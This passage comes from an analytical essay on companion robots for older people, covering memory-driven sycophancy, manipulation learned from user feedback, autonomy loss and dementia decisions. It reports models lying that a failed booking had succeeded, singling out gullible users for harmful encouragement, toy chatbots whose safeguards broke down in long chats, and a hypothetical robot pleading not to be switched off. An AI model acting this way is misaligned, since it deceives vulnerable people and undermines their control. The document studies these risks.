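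*The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines what makes a model drift from its assistant character. The axis is a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model keeps to that character. The researchers compared 15,000 user messages with the model's position on the axis in its replies. Bounded tasks, technical explanations and how-to questions kept the model in character. It drifted when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed it to reflect on its own workings or asked it to write in a particular voice.

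Reminding Mrs Adler to take a tablet is a bounded task, but companionship consists largely of open-ended conversations, such as listening to her grief. However, the study measured character, so it does not show how often moral conduct also gets worse.

Tests of talking toys come closer to the case of a robot in a home. In 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four talking toys sold for children aged 3 to 12 (Data Privacy and Security Insider). Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* reports that the safeguards of three of them, a teddy bear called Kumma, a rocket called Grok and a robot called Miko 3, slowly broke down in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) says that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match.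 FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that one toy brought up sexual ideas the testers had not mentioned, so their questions cannot have been the only cause of what it said.

The tests covered only three toys and had no controlled comparison, so they cannot show whether the failures came from the length of a conversation or its subject. But they show that safeguards which hold in the first few minutes may fail later. Some of the failures were fixable. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI, whose model ran the Kumma bear, suspended the toy's maker. When Kumma returned to sale, PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches.

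### When a claim becomes a note

A note that an assistant saves from one conversation can influence every later one. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied assistants that decide for themselves what to write down. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user makes a doubtful claim in a first chat. The researchers then wipe that chat and ask three neutral questions in a new one, so that only the assistant's own notes can carry the claim across. They ran the tasks with sixteen models on two assistant frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

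One user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and that people should catalogue everything instead. The assistant notes this as the user's preference. The user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning cataloguing, and the assistant tells the client to catalogue every item.

In later answers, assistants relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of cases when they had saved it and in 35.6% when they had not. Assistants may be more likely to save claims they already accept, which could explain part of this gap. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points among runs of the same task, and in all 32 combinations of model and framework, the assistant sided with the user more often after saving the claim.

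The assistants also altered claims when saving them. In 38.8% of runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a settled fact. In 25.0%, they left out where the claim came from. When the follow-up questions came from a different domain, the assistants relied on the claim in 43.4% of cases if they had saved it and 17.8% if they had not.

Newer models did much better overall. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for its successor, GPT-6-Sol. But for the newest models from four companies, a saved claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. These models challenge more claims in conversation and save fewer, so more of the remaining risk comes from the claims they do save.

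### Mrs Adler's tenth conversation

An invented example shows how these effects could combine in a home. In her first conversation with the robot, Mrs Adler cannot find her brooch and says that her care worker took it. The robot responds sympathetically, and its memory system writes "The care worker stole Mrs Adler's brooch." She returns to the subject over the following weeks, and the system adds "Mrs Adler is anxious about the care worker's thefts" and "Mrs Adler hides her purse on Thursdays because of the care worker." In the tenth conversation she asks only whether the care worker should help her tidy the bedroom. The memory system retrieves all three notes, and the robot advises her to keep the care worker out.

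All three notes go back to one complaint, but the model has no way to detect this. Suppose the robot starts with a 5% estimate that the care worker steals, and that Mrs Adler would be three times as likely to complain if this were true as if it were false. One complaint should raise the estimate to about 14%. Counting the three notes as independent evidence would raise it to about 59%. A language model does not do this calculation, but it can make the same mistake. The robot's replies can add to the error if the memory system stores them. Guo and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop, though they did not measure it.

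The missing source also weakens the fixed limit on repeating accusations as fact. Once the note no longer includes the words "Mrs Adler said", a program that checks the robot's sentences against its records will find the accusation recorded as fact. If the daughter then asks how the care worker is getting on, the robot may tell her about the alleged theft as fact, and the program will let the sentence through.

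A better note would record who said what, when, and what other evidence the robot has: "On 3 March Mrs Adler said that the care worker had taken her brooch. The robot did not see this. Nobody has confirmed it." Later notes that depend on this one should link back to it, so that the system can correct them all if the brooch turns up behind a cushion.

Mrs Adler could not fix the problem just by telling the robot that she was mistaken. Mao and colleagues tested corrections with one model, MiniMax-M3. On Hermes-Agent, when the user took the claim back in conversation, failures on questions in the same domain fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the assistant to correct or delete the note reduced them to 30.3%. Even after two requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. Someone should therefore check the robot's stored notes rather than rely on its assurance that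 it has forgotten.

Deleting every accusation would also be wrong, because a dated record of Mrs Adler's complaints, in her own words, could help whoever investigates them.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Cost in personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect risky memories and add a reminder | Harmful replies fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS | Little or no loss of recall with two memory systems, a large loss with A-Mem |
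| Instruct the system not to save claims | Reliance on claims fell from 35.3% to 29.3% on Hermes-Agent | The robot forgets more, by an unmeasured amount |
| Treat every note as unverified | Reliance on claims in the same domain fell from 36.3% to 27.8% on Hermes-Agent | The robot also doubts notes that are true |
| Record a claim as a claim | Indirect: answers sided with claims most often when notes had promoted them | Probably small |
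| Judge the request once without memory | Indirect: models without memory gave fewer harmful replies | The robot may miss dangers that only its memory reveals |
| Store more abstract memories | Mem0 had the lowest rate of harmful replies for four of five models | The robot may forget useful details |

Guo and colleagues' detection-and-reflection remedy leaves the memories in place. Before answering, the system picks out any memories that might make the request look acceptable. It then writes a short reminder not to let personal information excuse the request. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful replies by an average of 27.4% across three memory systems. The rate of harmful replies fell below the model's no-memory rate of 23.1% with MemOS and MemU, but only from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem.

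The researchers measured the loss in recall with LoCoMo, a test of whether a system can answer questions about a user's past conversations. The scores hardly changed with MemOS and MemU. With A-Mem the score fell from 29.95, but the paper gives two figures for the lower score, 24.38 and 21.16.

The reminder could make a companion robot turn away someone in distress, a problem that LoCoMo does not measure and that matters more for this kind of robot. The instructions for writing the reminder list distress and hopelessness among the reasons to refuse, and allow gentle redirection only after the refusal. If Mrs Adler said that her life felt pointless, a robot following them might turn her away before offering any comfort. A home version would need to keep listening to her even when it refuses to help with something dangerous.

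Filters on what the robot stores act earlier. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a strong instruction not to save the claim reduced failures to about the level seen when the assistant had saved nothing, while a mild warning helped much less. Treating every note as unverified reduced failures further, but Mao and colleagues did not measure how this affects notes that deserve trust. If Mrs Adler has told the robot that she is allergic to penicillin, it should take that more seriously than her opinion of the neighbours. Recording the source and status of each claim would let the robot make this distinction, though the notes would be longer and checking them would take some work.

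Storing memories in a more abstract form can greatly reduce what a system recalls. When Hu and colleagues ran the LoCoMo memory benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 scored 11.6 and MemOS 44.1. A robot that recalled as little as Mem0 would struggle to ask about yesterday's sore back. Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. With GPT-4o-mini, the most effective methods reduced the misuse of memory by up to 20%, but they often lowered the LoCoMo score, by up to 8.5%. The methods that kept the score stable reduced misuse by at most 6.7%.

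Judging a request once without memory builds on a suggestion by Jain and colleagues that systems could detect sycophancy by comparing a reply with one produced without context. The second judgement takes extra time and can miss dangers that only memory would reveal. A request for the usual painkiller looks harmless unless the robot remembers that Mrs Adler takes a blood thinner. The judgement without memory should therefore be able to stop the robot from helping with something harmful, but never to cancel a warning based on her medical history.

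In disputes such as the one over the brooch, the robot could first decide what it may say using only the attributed record and what it has observed, then use Mrs Adler's profile to choose a gentle way of saying it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest summarising profiles differently or leaving them out when a question calls for correction. None of these studies tested this two-step approach, and the second step could still soften a correction so much that she wouldn't notice it.

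## When the robot and the person change each other

People adjust to the machines they live with. If Mrs Adler's robot always reads her post aloud, she may stop looking for her glasses, and after a few weeks the robot's records will show that she never reads her own post. Its software then counts her adjustment to the robot as evidence that it was right to read to her. Andriella and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop between the robot's model of a person and how it treats them.

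A robot's mistake about a person is harder to correct when acting on the mistake can make it true. If the robot wrongly concludes that Mrs Adler dislikes company, one accepted invitation can show that it was wrong. But if it wrongly concludes that she needs help with her post and starts reading it for her, she may lose the habit of reading it herself. A test would then confirm that she needs help.

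### Why every score goes up

An invented example shows how this looks to the manufacturer. Suppose Mrs Adler does 90% of her household jobs herself, such as ringing the pharmacy and writing the shopping list. Each month the robot predicts that she will do the same share as the month before, and it takes over the rest. She does a tenth less than it predicts, because she is out of practice and has help available. After a year she does about a quarter of the jobs. The robot's prediction error has fallen from 9 percentage points in the first month to less than 3 in the twelfth, so its model of her appears to be improving.

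The constant decline of a tenth is an assumption, and a real person might stop handing over jobs much sooner. But the usual engagement score would also rise, because she speaks to the robot whenever something needs doing, and so would compliance, because she no longer argues about jobs she has stopped thinking of as hers. Andriella and colleagues point out that anticipating people's needs and sparing them effort can erode their autonomy, yet count as success on measures of engagement, compliance and efficiency. They also suspect that researchers in human-robot interaction look for benefits more often than for risks.

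To notice the loop, someone has to measure what Mrs Adler can do without the robot. A care worker could ask her every few months to order a prescription herself and compare the result with how she managed when the robot arrived.

### Training on approval

The loop becomes stronger if the developer also trains the language model on its users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's replies. The researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

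Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and gave worse ratings when told about it. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when people were unsure whether to try something harmful.

Every user in these tests rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style conversations with a population in which only 2% of users did. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, but behaved properly with everyone else. It could still identify them when the descriptions did not say they were gullible.

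This kind of harm is hard to see in averages, because even if every reply to those users were harmful, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored the same after training as before.

Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but raised the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in such weather.

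Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they concede that some were unrealistic. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. However, the role of personal information does carry over to companion robots. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who judges its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Years of conversation may give a companion robot information about which of its owners are lonely.

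In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. According to OpenAI, the causes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and user trials, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI afterwards promised to treat such concerns as grounds for blocking a release. Jain and colleagues still found sycophancy in the later GPT 5.1.

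### Whose preferences count?

Suppose that in January Mrs Adler looks forward to playing cards with a friend every Thursday. By November, after months with a robot that never interrupts or loses its temper, she finds the friend tiring and would rather stay in. The robot has harmed her if we judge by her preferences in January, but served her well if we judge by those in November.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this puzzle a mathematical form. Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action by how much the person wants it. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's own actions can change. In simplified notation, R(*a* | θ) is the score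 that someone in state θ gives to action *a*. A designer could then maximise either of these totals:

Real-time reward: Σₜ R(*aₜ* | θₜ)

Initial reward: Σₜ R(*aₜ* | θ₀)

Real-time reward scores each action by the person's state of mind at that moment, and initial reward scores every action by the state of mind at the start.

In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would score exposure at −100 now, but at +100 once he believes the theories. Over three steps, exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further step adds another 100. A system that maximises real-time reward over more than two steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he initially opposed this.

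Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this. But if he already believes the theories when the system arrives, it will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages them even though he would have come to question them.

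We cannot tell from the numbers alone which preferences deserve priority. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same scores can make the influence look welcome. For example, Mrs Adler might hate the idea of a choir, join because the robot encouraged her, and come to love it. The researchers compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so restrictive that in many situations the only acceptable action is to do nothing.

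They find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help one another without having solved this problem. A companion robot can also manage with a partial solution. If the robot helped to change Mrs Adler's preferences, its designers can refuse to count that change as evidence that it acted well. The robot can also remind her of what she used to want: "In January you said cards on Thursday were the best part of your week. Shall I stop arranging them?" She is still free to change her mind, but she can consider her earlier view first. This will not help if she has changed so much that her earlier view means nothing to her.

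### What studies with people have found

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial by a Google DeepMind team, found that personalisation had less effect than these arguments might suggest. The team analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a description of the participant based on a survey, and the third had no personal information.

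Participants' ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot averaged just over 4 and rose by about 0.15 points a day. They also came to find it more competent and useful. These increases were similar for all three versions, so repeated exposure seems to have mattered more than personalisation. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day.

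Personalisation did affect what people disclosed. The number of personal details in their messages grew by about 0.25 a day with the version that remembered them, compared with 0.16 for the version without personal information. This result is tentative because the difference in the average number of details narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants did not report that the personalised conversations were more intimate. If this also happens in homes, a robot's model of its owner could grow faster than she realises.

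The trial also found signs of an effect on other relationships. People who used the version with memory, or the one with no personal information, ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who used the survey version showed no such drop in comfort with friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, which makes it a less natural substitute for a person, but they did not test this.

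Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their main study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent just as much time with others, but rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one.

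The drop in satisfaction is small, and it may come from comparing the chatbot with other people. People felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. This narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. A separate study of 1,099 people found no sign that one sycophantic conversation made users blame the other person more in a conflict, which counts against one rival explanation for the drop.

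In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A manufacturer that let customers pick a style would therefore give many of them a sycophantic robot.

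Both of these studies used text. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) provides early evidence with a physical robot. In two retirement villages, a humanoid robot called Pepper taught residents about the Seven Wonders of the World in eight sessions over four weeks. The researchers analysed data from 14 people aged 61 to 90. Most had low or medium attachment to Pepper, and attachment did not change significantly over time. Two people were highly attached when the researchers first measured attachment, after four sessions, and remained so. Both had met a version of Pepper that displayed emotions, but so had eight others.

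The sessions lasted between five and eight minutes, so each person spent about an hour at most with Pepper. The robot followed a script while a researcher prompted it. Thirteen of the 14 people had a partner and said they were not lonely. A manufacturer can therefore learn little from this group's low attachment about how attached a widow might become to a robot she talks to every evening.

None of these studies tested the whole loop, in which the robot and the person change each other. Pepper did not adapt to anyone, and Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots kept no memory between conversations. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot built up memories, but only for five days and on topics that the researchers chose. If Mrs Adler talks to her robot for an hour a day, after two days she will have spent more time with it than those participants spent with the chatbot in total. The studies therefore cannot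 show whether the effects level off or accumulate over years, whether people lose skills, or whether they recover them when the robot is gone. Ibrahim and colleagues say that how their effects develop over months or years remains an open question.

### Losing the habit of deciding

Andriella and colleagues define the erosion of autonomy as a gradual loss of a person's capacity, opportunity or motivation to decide and act independently. A robot can cause it without coercion, by helping too early or too much, until the person leaves decisions to the robot and loses confidence in her own ability. The important difference is between support, which helps someone to act, and substitution, which replaces her judgement or effort.

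The same action by the robot can help a person carry out her decision or take the decision away from her. If Mrs Adler's hands hurt and she asks the robot to order her groceries, she still decides what to eat. But if it orders the usual groceries before she has thought about them, it has made the decision for her, even if she would have chosen the same food. Letting her override the order does not solve this, because she has to have a different meal in mind before she can object.

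There is little evidence of lasting harm. Akbulut and colleagues found no difference between their three groups in people's general confidence in their abilities, but five days is too short for skills to fade. Andriella and colleagues cite a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal, which shows that dependence can occur, but not how often. Dependence is a bigger problem for someone who can't sleep when the robot breaks down than for someone who relies on it to read small print, for whom it may simply be a useful tool.

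### Does a body make influence stronger?

There are good reasons to expect a companion robot to change the person who uses it. A robot can finish a task physically, so the person has nothing left to do. It is harder to ignore than a message on a screen, and people readily attribute intentions to it. Andriella and colleagues add that people expect competence from anything presented as a carer or tutor, so they may question a care robot less as they come to depend on it more.

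Experiments on the effects of a robot's physical presence have had mixed results. A review of 65 studies found that people generally viewed physical robots more favourably than virtual ones, and sometimes performed tasks better with them. In healthcare studies, people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet computer. Students learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from the same tutoring by voice or on a screen.

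Other experiments found no difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, or between a robot and a smart speaker. In one study of children playing games, a physical body made no difference to how attractive or involving they found the character, though they enjoyed it more when it also gestured. A body seems to affect enjoyment and obedience more consistently than trust. This matters for safety because a person may follow a robot's suggestions without trusting it any more than a screen. Results from text systems may therefore understate a home robot's influence, but nobody yet knows by how much.

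### Acceptable influence and manipulation

A robot has to influence people for its reminders to be useful. Andriella and colleagues consider influence acceptable when it serves the person's own goals, is open, and allows informed refusal. Manipulation exploits someone's thinking or feelings mainly to serve the system's or the designer's objectives. A system that learns from engagement can arrive at manipulation by trial and error, without anyone intending it.

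Suppose a robot encourages Mrs Adler to exercise because she has said she wants to walk to the shop again by June. "You wanted to reach the shop by June. Shall we go now, or leave it for today?" meets every criterion. "I'll be so disappointed if you stay in" serves the same goal, but it does so by making her feel guilty about feelings the robot does not have. If she had never set the goal and the manufacturer earned a fee for each recorded walk, even a polite prompt would be doubtful, although walking is good for her. She would at least need to know about the fee.

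Discouraging a visit is harder to judge. "You were tired after she came last time. Are you sure?" may be true, but it also resembles the question about New York's weather, and a robot whose reward depends on conversation time gains if the friend stays away. The advice would be acceptable if the friend had a bad cold and Mrs Adler's doctor had warned her about infections, provided the robot gave that reason and left the choice to her. An inspector could not always distinguish the two cases from a single sentence, but could check over fifty conversations whether the robot questions visits more often than it questions another hour of talking with it.

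The clearest case is a robot that asks not to be switched off. If it says "Please don't, I get frightened", it makes a false claim, serves none of Mrs Adler's goals and makes it unpleasant for her to use a control she is entitled to use. The robot may tell her once that it can't call for help while it is off, because that affects her safety, but it should then let her switch it off.

Banning all emotional expression would go too far. In a study by van Maris and colleagues, the few participants who called Pepper's displays of emotion deceptive still found them acceptable, because without them the robot would have seemed too much like a machine. A cheerful voice is a matter of manner, but it becomes manipulative when the robot uses it to get something the person has not agreed to.

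The weak point in this account is that it relies on the person's own goals, which the robot may have shaped. If Mrs Adler now says she wants to spend every day with the robot, keeping her indoors serves her stated goal. Designers therefore need a record of what she wanted before the robot could have influenced her much. When a change in her goals would give the robot a larger part in her life, someone other than the robot should talk it over with her.

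### Weakening the loop

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the robot for approval, except in matters of manner such as its volume or choice of greeting. For everything else, the reward could depend on goals that the person has set, measured some time later. If Mrs Adler wants to reach the shop by June, the reward would depend on whether she gets there and is glad of it, not on whether she thanked the robot along the way. Williams and colleagues warn that any form of feedback can be gamed to some extent, and a robot rewarded for each walk might nag her, so it would still need fixed limits on pressure and deception.

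Developers can also limit how far ahead the software plans. Bob's system gains from changing him only if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider a short planning horizon useful but imperfect, because it can create other incentives to influence people.

The robot can check whether its model of Mrs Adler is still right by deliberately varying what it does. It might leave the post unread one morning a week, or suggest music outside her usual choices. Andriella and colleagues recommend that a robot keep exploring to some extent for as long as it is used, but they warn that unpredictability can distress some people, such as autistic children, and suggest introducing changes gradually and openly. The robot should never experiment with a dangerous medicine or with its response to a fall.

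The robot can also leave tasks to the person. It could begin with a reminder, then offer a hint, and do the job itself only if she asks or waiting would be unsafe. In the invented calculation, this would slow the decline because she would keep practising. It would also show the robot what she can still do, which it cannot learn from jobs it has already taken over.

To address the comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues observed, the robot could encourage contact with other people. After Mrs Adler has talked about a quarrel with her sister, for example, it could ask whether she would like to ring her. Nobody has shown that such prompts restore satisfaction with other people. The participants who became less satisfied still spent as much time with others as before, so more phone calls may not be enough. The robot would also have to stop agreeing with everything Mrs Adler says, so that her sister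 does not have to compete with constant approval.

### Is this paternalistic?

Mrs Adler might object that, at 82, she has written enough shopping lists and bought a robot so that she would not have to write more. If the robot leaves the list to her for the good of her mind, its designers have put their idea of a good old age above hers. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps overriding people's preferences will make them feel controlled, and they note that some older adults find it infantilising to have a companion robot imposed on them.

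The paternalism objection does not apply equally to all the remedies. Removing approval from the training reward is not paternalistic, because Mrs Adler can still ask for silence or help, and the robot can still provide them. Training just no longer rewards the software for making her want more of its company.

A robot that leaves tasks undone or prompts its owner to make phone calls is interfering with her, so she should be able to turn these behaviours off. The robot can explain once that people sometimes lose skills they stop using, and ask which jobs she wants to keep. If she hands over the shopping list but still wants to call the pharmacy herself, the robot should follow that choice and not test it every week. It could ask again after six months, or sooner if something relevant changes.

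Some paternalism remains, because the designers choose the settings she starts with and many people never change them. But a robot that takes over every job by default also affects how she will live, and does so without asking her. A default that leaves her the jobs she already does is easier to defend, because she can hand over a job at any time but may find it hard to take one back after a year without practice. This argument is weaker for someone who finds the jobs painful, so the robot should ask about pain before leaving her any jobs.

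## Declining capacity, relatives and visitors

Misselhorn does not intend her moral avatar for people with cognitive impairment, but researchers already place robots with people who have dementia, brain injuries or persistent delusions. These users may be the least able to notice that a robot has misjudged them, and their relatives often want a say in what it does.

### Robots already in such homes

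A University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in Brian and Brenda Marquis's flat in Durham, New Hampshire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*. Brian, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a wheelchair, looks after him. Several times a day, the robot leads Brian through exercises or prompts him to eat, drink or take his medicine. Brenda used to be afraid to leave him for long, but now she does her own shopping while the robot stays with him.

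The robot follows a programmed care protocol posted on the couple's wall. For example, it prompts Brian to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. This is closer to customisation than to personalisation, and a visiting nurse can read the rules, which she could not do with a learned profile. But the story covers only one contented household and does not describe what the robot does if Brian refuses lunch three days in a row.

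*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed five Japanese women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone. Three had mild cognitive impairment and two had psychosis that began late in life. For 18 months each had a small robot called RoBoHoN, which greeted her, chatted and gave the date and weather. All five continued to use it and four wanted to keep it afterwards, although the women and their families often found its replies slow, repetitive or irrelevant. Mood and loneliness scores did not consistently improve. One woman's loneliness score fell from 45 to 33 on a scale from 20 to 80. Another's depression score rose from 6 to 11 out of 15, which her doctors attributed to kidney disease.

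Some small incidents would matter more with a robot that made moral choices. When the robot stopped talking, one woman sometimes blamed an imaginary animal that she believed was persecuting her. Another woman sometimes felt watched. A third became confused when a replacement robot restarted its count of the days since its first activation. The women often asked for no new functions, while their families were interested in monitoring and reminders.

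The study shows that people with mild impairment can live with a simple robot for a long time. It cannot show that the robot helped them, because it had no comparison group and the pandemic may have changed how much company they had. The researchers also lost access to the conversation logs in January 2022, when a standard model replaced their customised one. RoBoHoN never had to decide whether to report a fall. An earlier trial of the same type of robot, *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023), included a more severely impaired user, an 88-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who had the robot for six months and could manage only one or two turns of conversation. Figueroa and colleagues obtained written consent from the participants and their adult children, which is a sensible precaution but does not settle who makes which decisions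 once the robot is in use.

### Capacity depends on the decision and the time

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand what a choice involves, weigh it up and communicate a decision. A person can have it for one choice and lack it for another. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, describes someone who can no longer run complicated business affairs but still grasps the stakes of choosing between home and an institution. Capacity can also change within a day. If Mrs Adler is usually confused in the evening, the robot should ask about her tablets after breakfast. If her profile said only "impaired", she would lose her say over tablets, visitors and bedtime all at once.

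The robot may be the first to notice a change, because it is there every day, but it should not conclude on its own that she has lost capacity. One woman in Nagata and colleagues' study said that her robot sometimes "turned away" from her, probably because her hearing loss led to misunderstandings. Software could easily mistake such misunderstandings for confusion. An infection, a new drug or grief can also make someone seem confused for a while.

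False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose that in one year 50 of 1,000 users lose the capacity to manage their medicines, and that the robot detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 people correctly and 95 wrongly. If a flag allowed the robot to ignore a person's refusals, those 95 people would wrongly lose control over their medicines.

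The robot can record what it observes, for instance that Mrs Adler asked the same question four times in an hour on six days in March. It can tell her this and offer to arrange an appointment. If she agrees, or agreed in advance, it can also send the observations to her doctor, who assesses whether she can make a particular decision. Until the doctor has done so, the robot should treat her choices as her own, except in an emergency.

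### Earlier wishes and present ones

Suppose Mrs Adler, at 82, hates video calls and always declines them. At 86 she has dementia and beams whenever her grandchildren appear on the robot's screen, but her value profile still gives privacy a high weight. Should the robot keep declining the calls?

Dworkin argues for honouring the decisions people made before they developed serious dementia. He thinks we respect people's choices, even those they know are bad for them, such as smoking, because choosing lets them shape a life by their own values. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so her earlier decisions keep their authority, even when they conflict with what she wants now.

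Dworkin illustrates this with a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. If the man changes his mind while competent, his new decision counts. But if an accident leaves him deranged and he then demands a transfusion, Dworkin thinks that giving him one would violate his autonomy. He admits that this view has harsh consequences, since it could mean refusing life-prolonging care to a patient who pleads for it. He allows that there may be good reasons other than autonomy to give the care.

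The best-known test case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and struck a visiting medical student as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin later imagined that she had signed a document refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and argued for following it. He called her pleasure in painting an experiential interest. He held that her critical interests, which concern what makes her life as a whole a good one, matter more and that she had settled them before she became ill.

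The law professor Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that we should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She wants decisions based on the patient's present interests. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* summarises her reasoning that privacy and dignity matter to a typical competent adult but may no longer affect the wellbeing of someone with severely impaired mental abilities.

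Others look for evidence of the person's own values both before and after her capacity declines. Carter discusses the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who argues that even people with advanced dementia can value things, not merely desire them. That is, they can think they are right to care about something, their self-worth can depend on it, and it can matter to them apart from how it feels. Carter would have decision-makers infer the person's authentic preferences from both her past decisions and her current settled dispositions, which sometimes means overruling an earlier directive.

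These arguments are mainly about medical treatment, often life-saving, but they also apply to a value profile. Dworkin requires an actual past decision that anticipated the present circumstances, and he rejects inferences from a person's habits. If the robot inferred Mrs Adler's weight on privacy from the calls she used to decline, that weight has no authority even on his theory and is at most evidence about her interests. So in the ordinary version of the case, Dworkin and Dresser can both accept letting her have her calls.

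Suppose Mrs Adler once told the robot, "If I lose my mind, no video calls. I don't want the children to remember me like that," but now smiles at the screen during calls. Dworkin would give her earlier wish great weight, while Dresser would focus on her present enjoyment. A robot should not resolve that dispute by itself. But it can follow many earlier wishes without making the person worse off now. If Mrs Adler asked at 82 that her son should never hear what she said about his divorce, the robot can keep the secret when she is 86, whether Dworkin or Dresser is right.

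### Freezing the profile, following the person or asking someone

| What the robot does with the profile | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes it when her capacity declines | She made clear decisions about this situation in advance | It preserves old mistakes and ignores new pleasures and fears |
| Lets it follow her present reactions | Food, music, company and other everyday comforts | It records a bad day, pressure from a visitor or the illness itself as a change of values |
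| Passes the decision to a named person | Serious choices, and conflicts between earlier and present wishes | The person is unreachable, exhausted or stands to gain |

The robot can use Mrs Adler's current preferences, her explicit statements and the judgement of a named person for different decisions. It can follow what she enjoys now when it chooses music or offers a call. For health, money and privacy, it should stop learning weights from her reactions once a doctor has found that she can't make the decision concerned. It keeps her explicit statements on file, dated and in her own words. If they conflict with what she wants now and the matter is serious, the named person decides. If that person would benefit from the decision, a second person should be involved. For example, the named person might be a son who would inherit any money not spent on a paid carer.

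Someone should also review the profile with Mrs Adler while she can still correct it, preferably without her family in the room. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* lists inappropriate caregiver involvement as one reason to doubt advance directives, and a relative could influence her answers to the robot's scenarios just as easily.

A mismatch between an owner's choices and the robot's old profile of her is poor evidence that she has lost capacity. Dworkin suggests that choices radically different from a person's previous values may indicate such a loss, but people also change for ordinary reasons. At eighteen, Carter was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, and later dropped the idea. If a robot treated every departure from the profile as a symptom, its owner could not change her mind without the robot doubting her capacity.

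### People with authority and people with a stake

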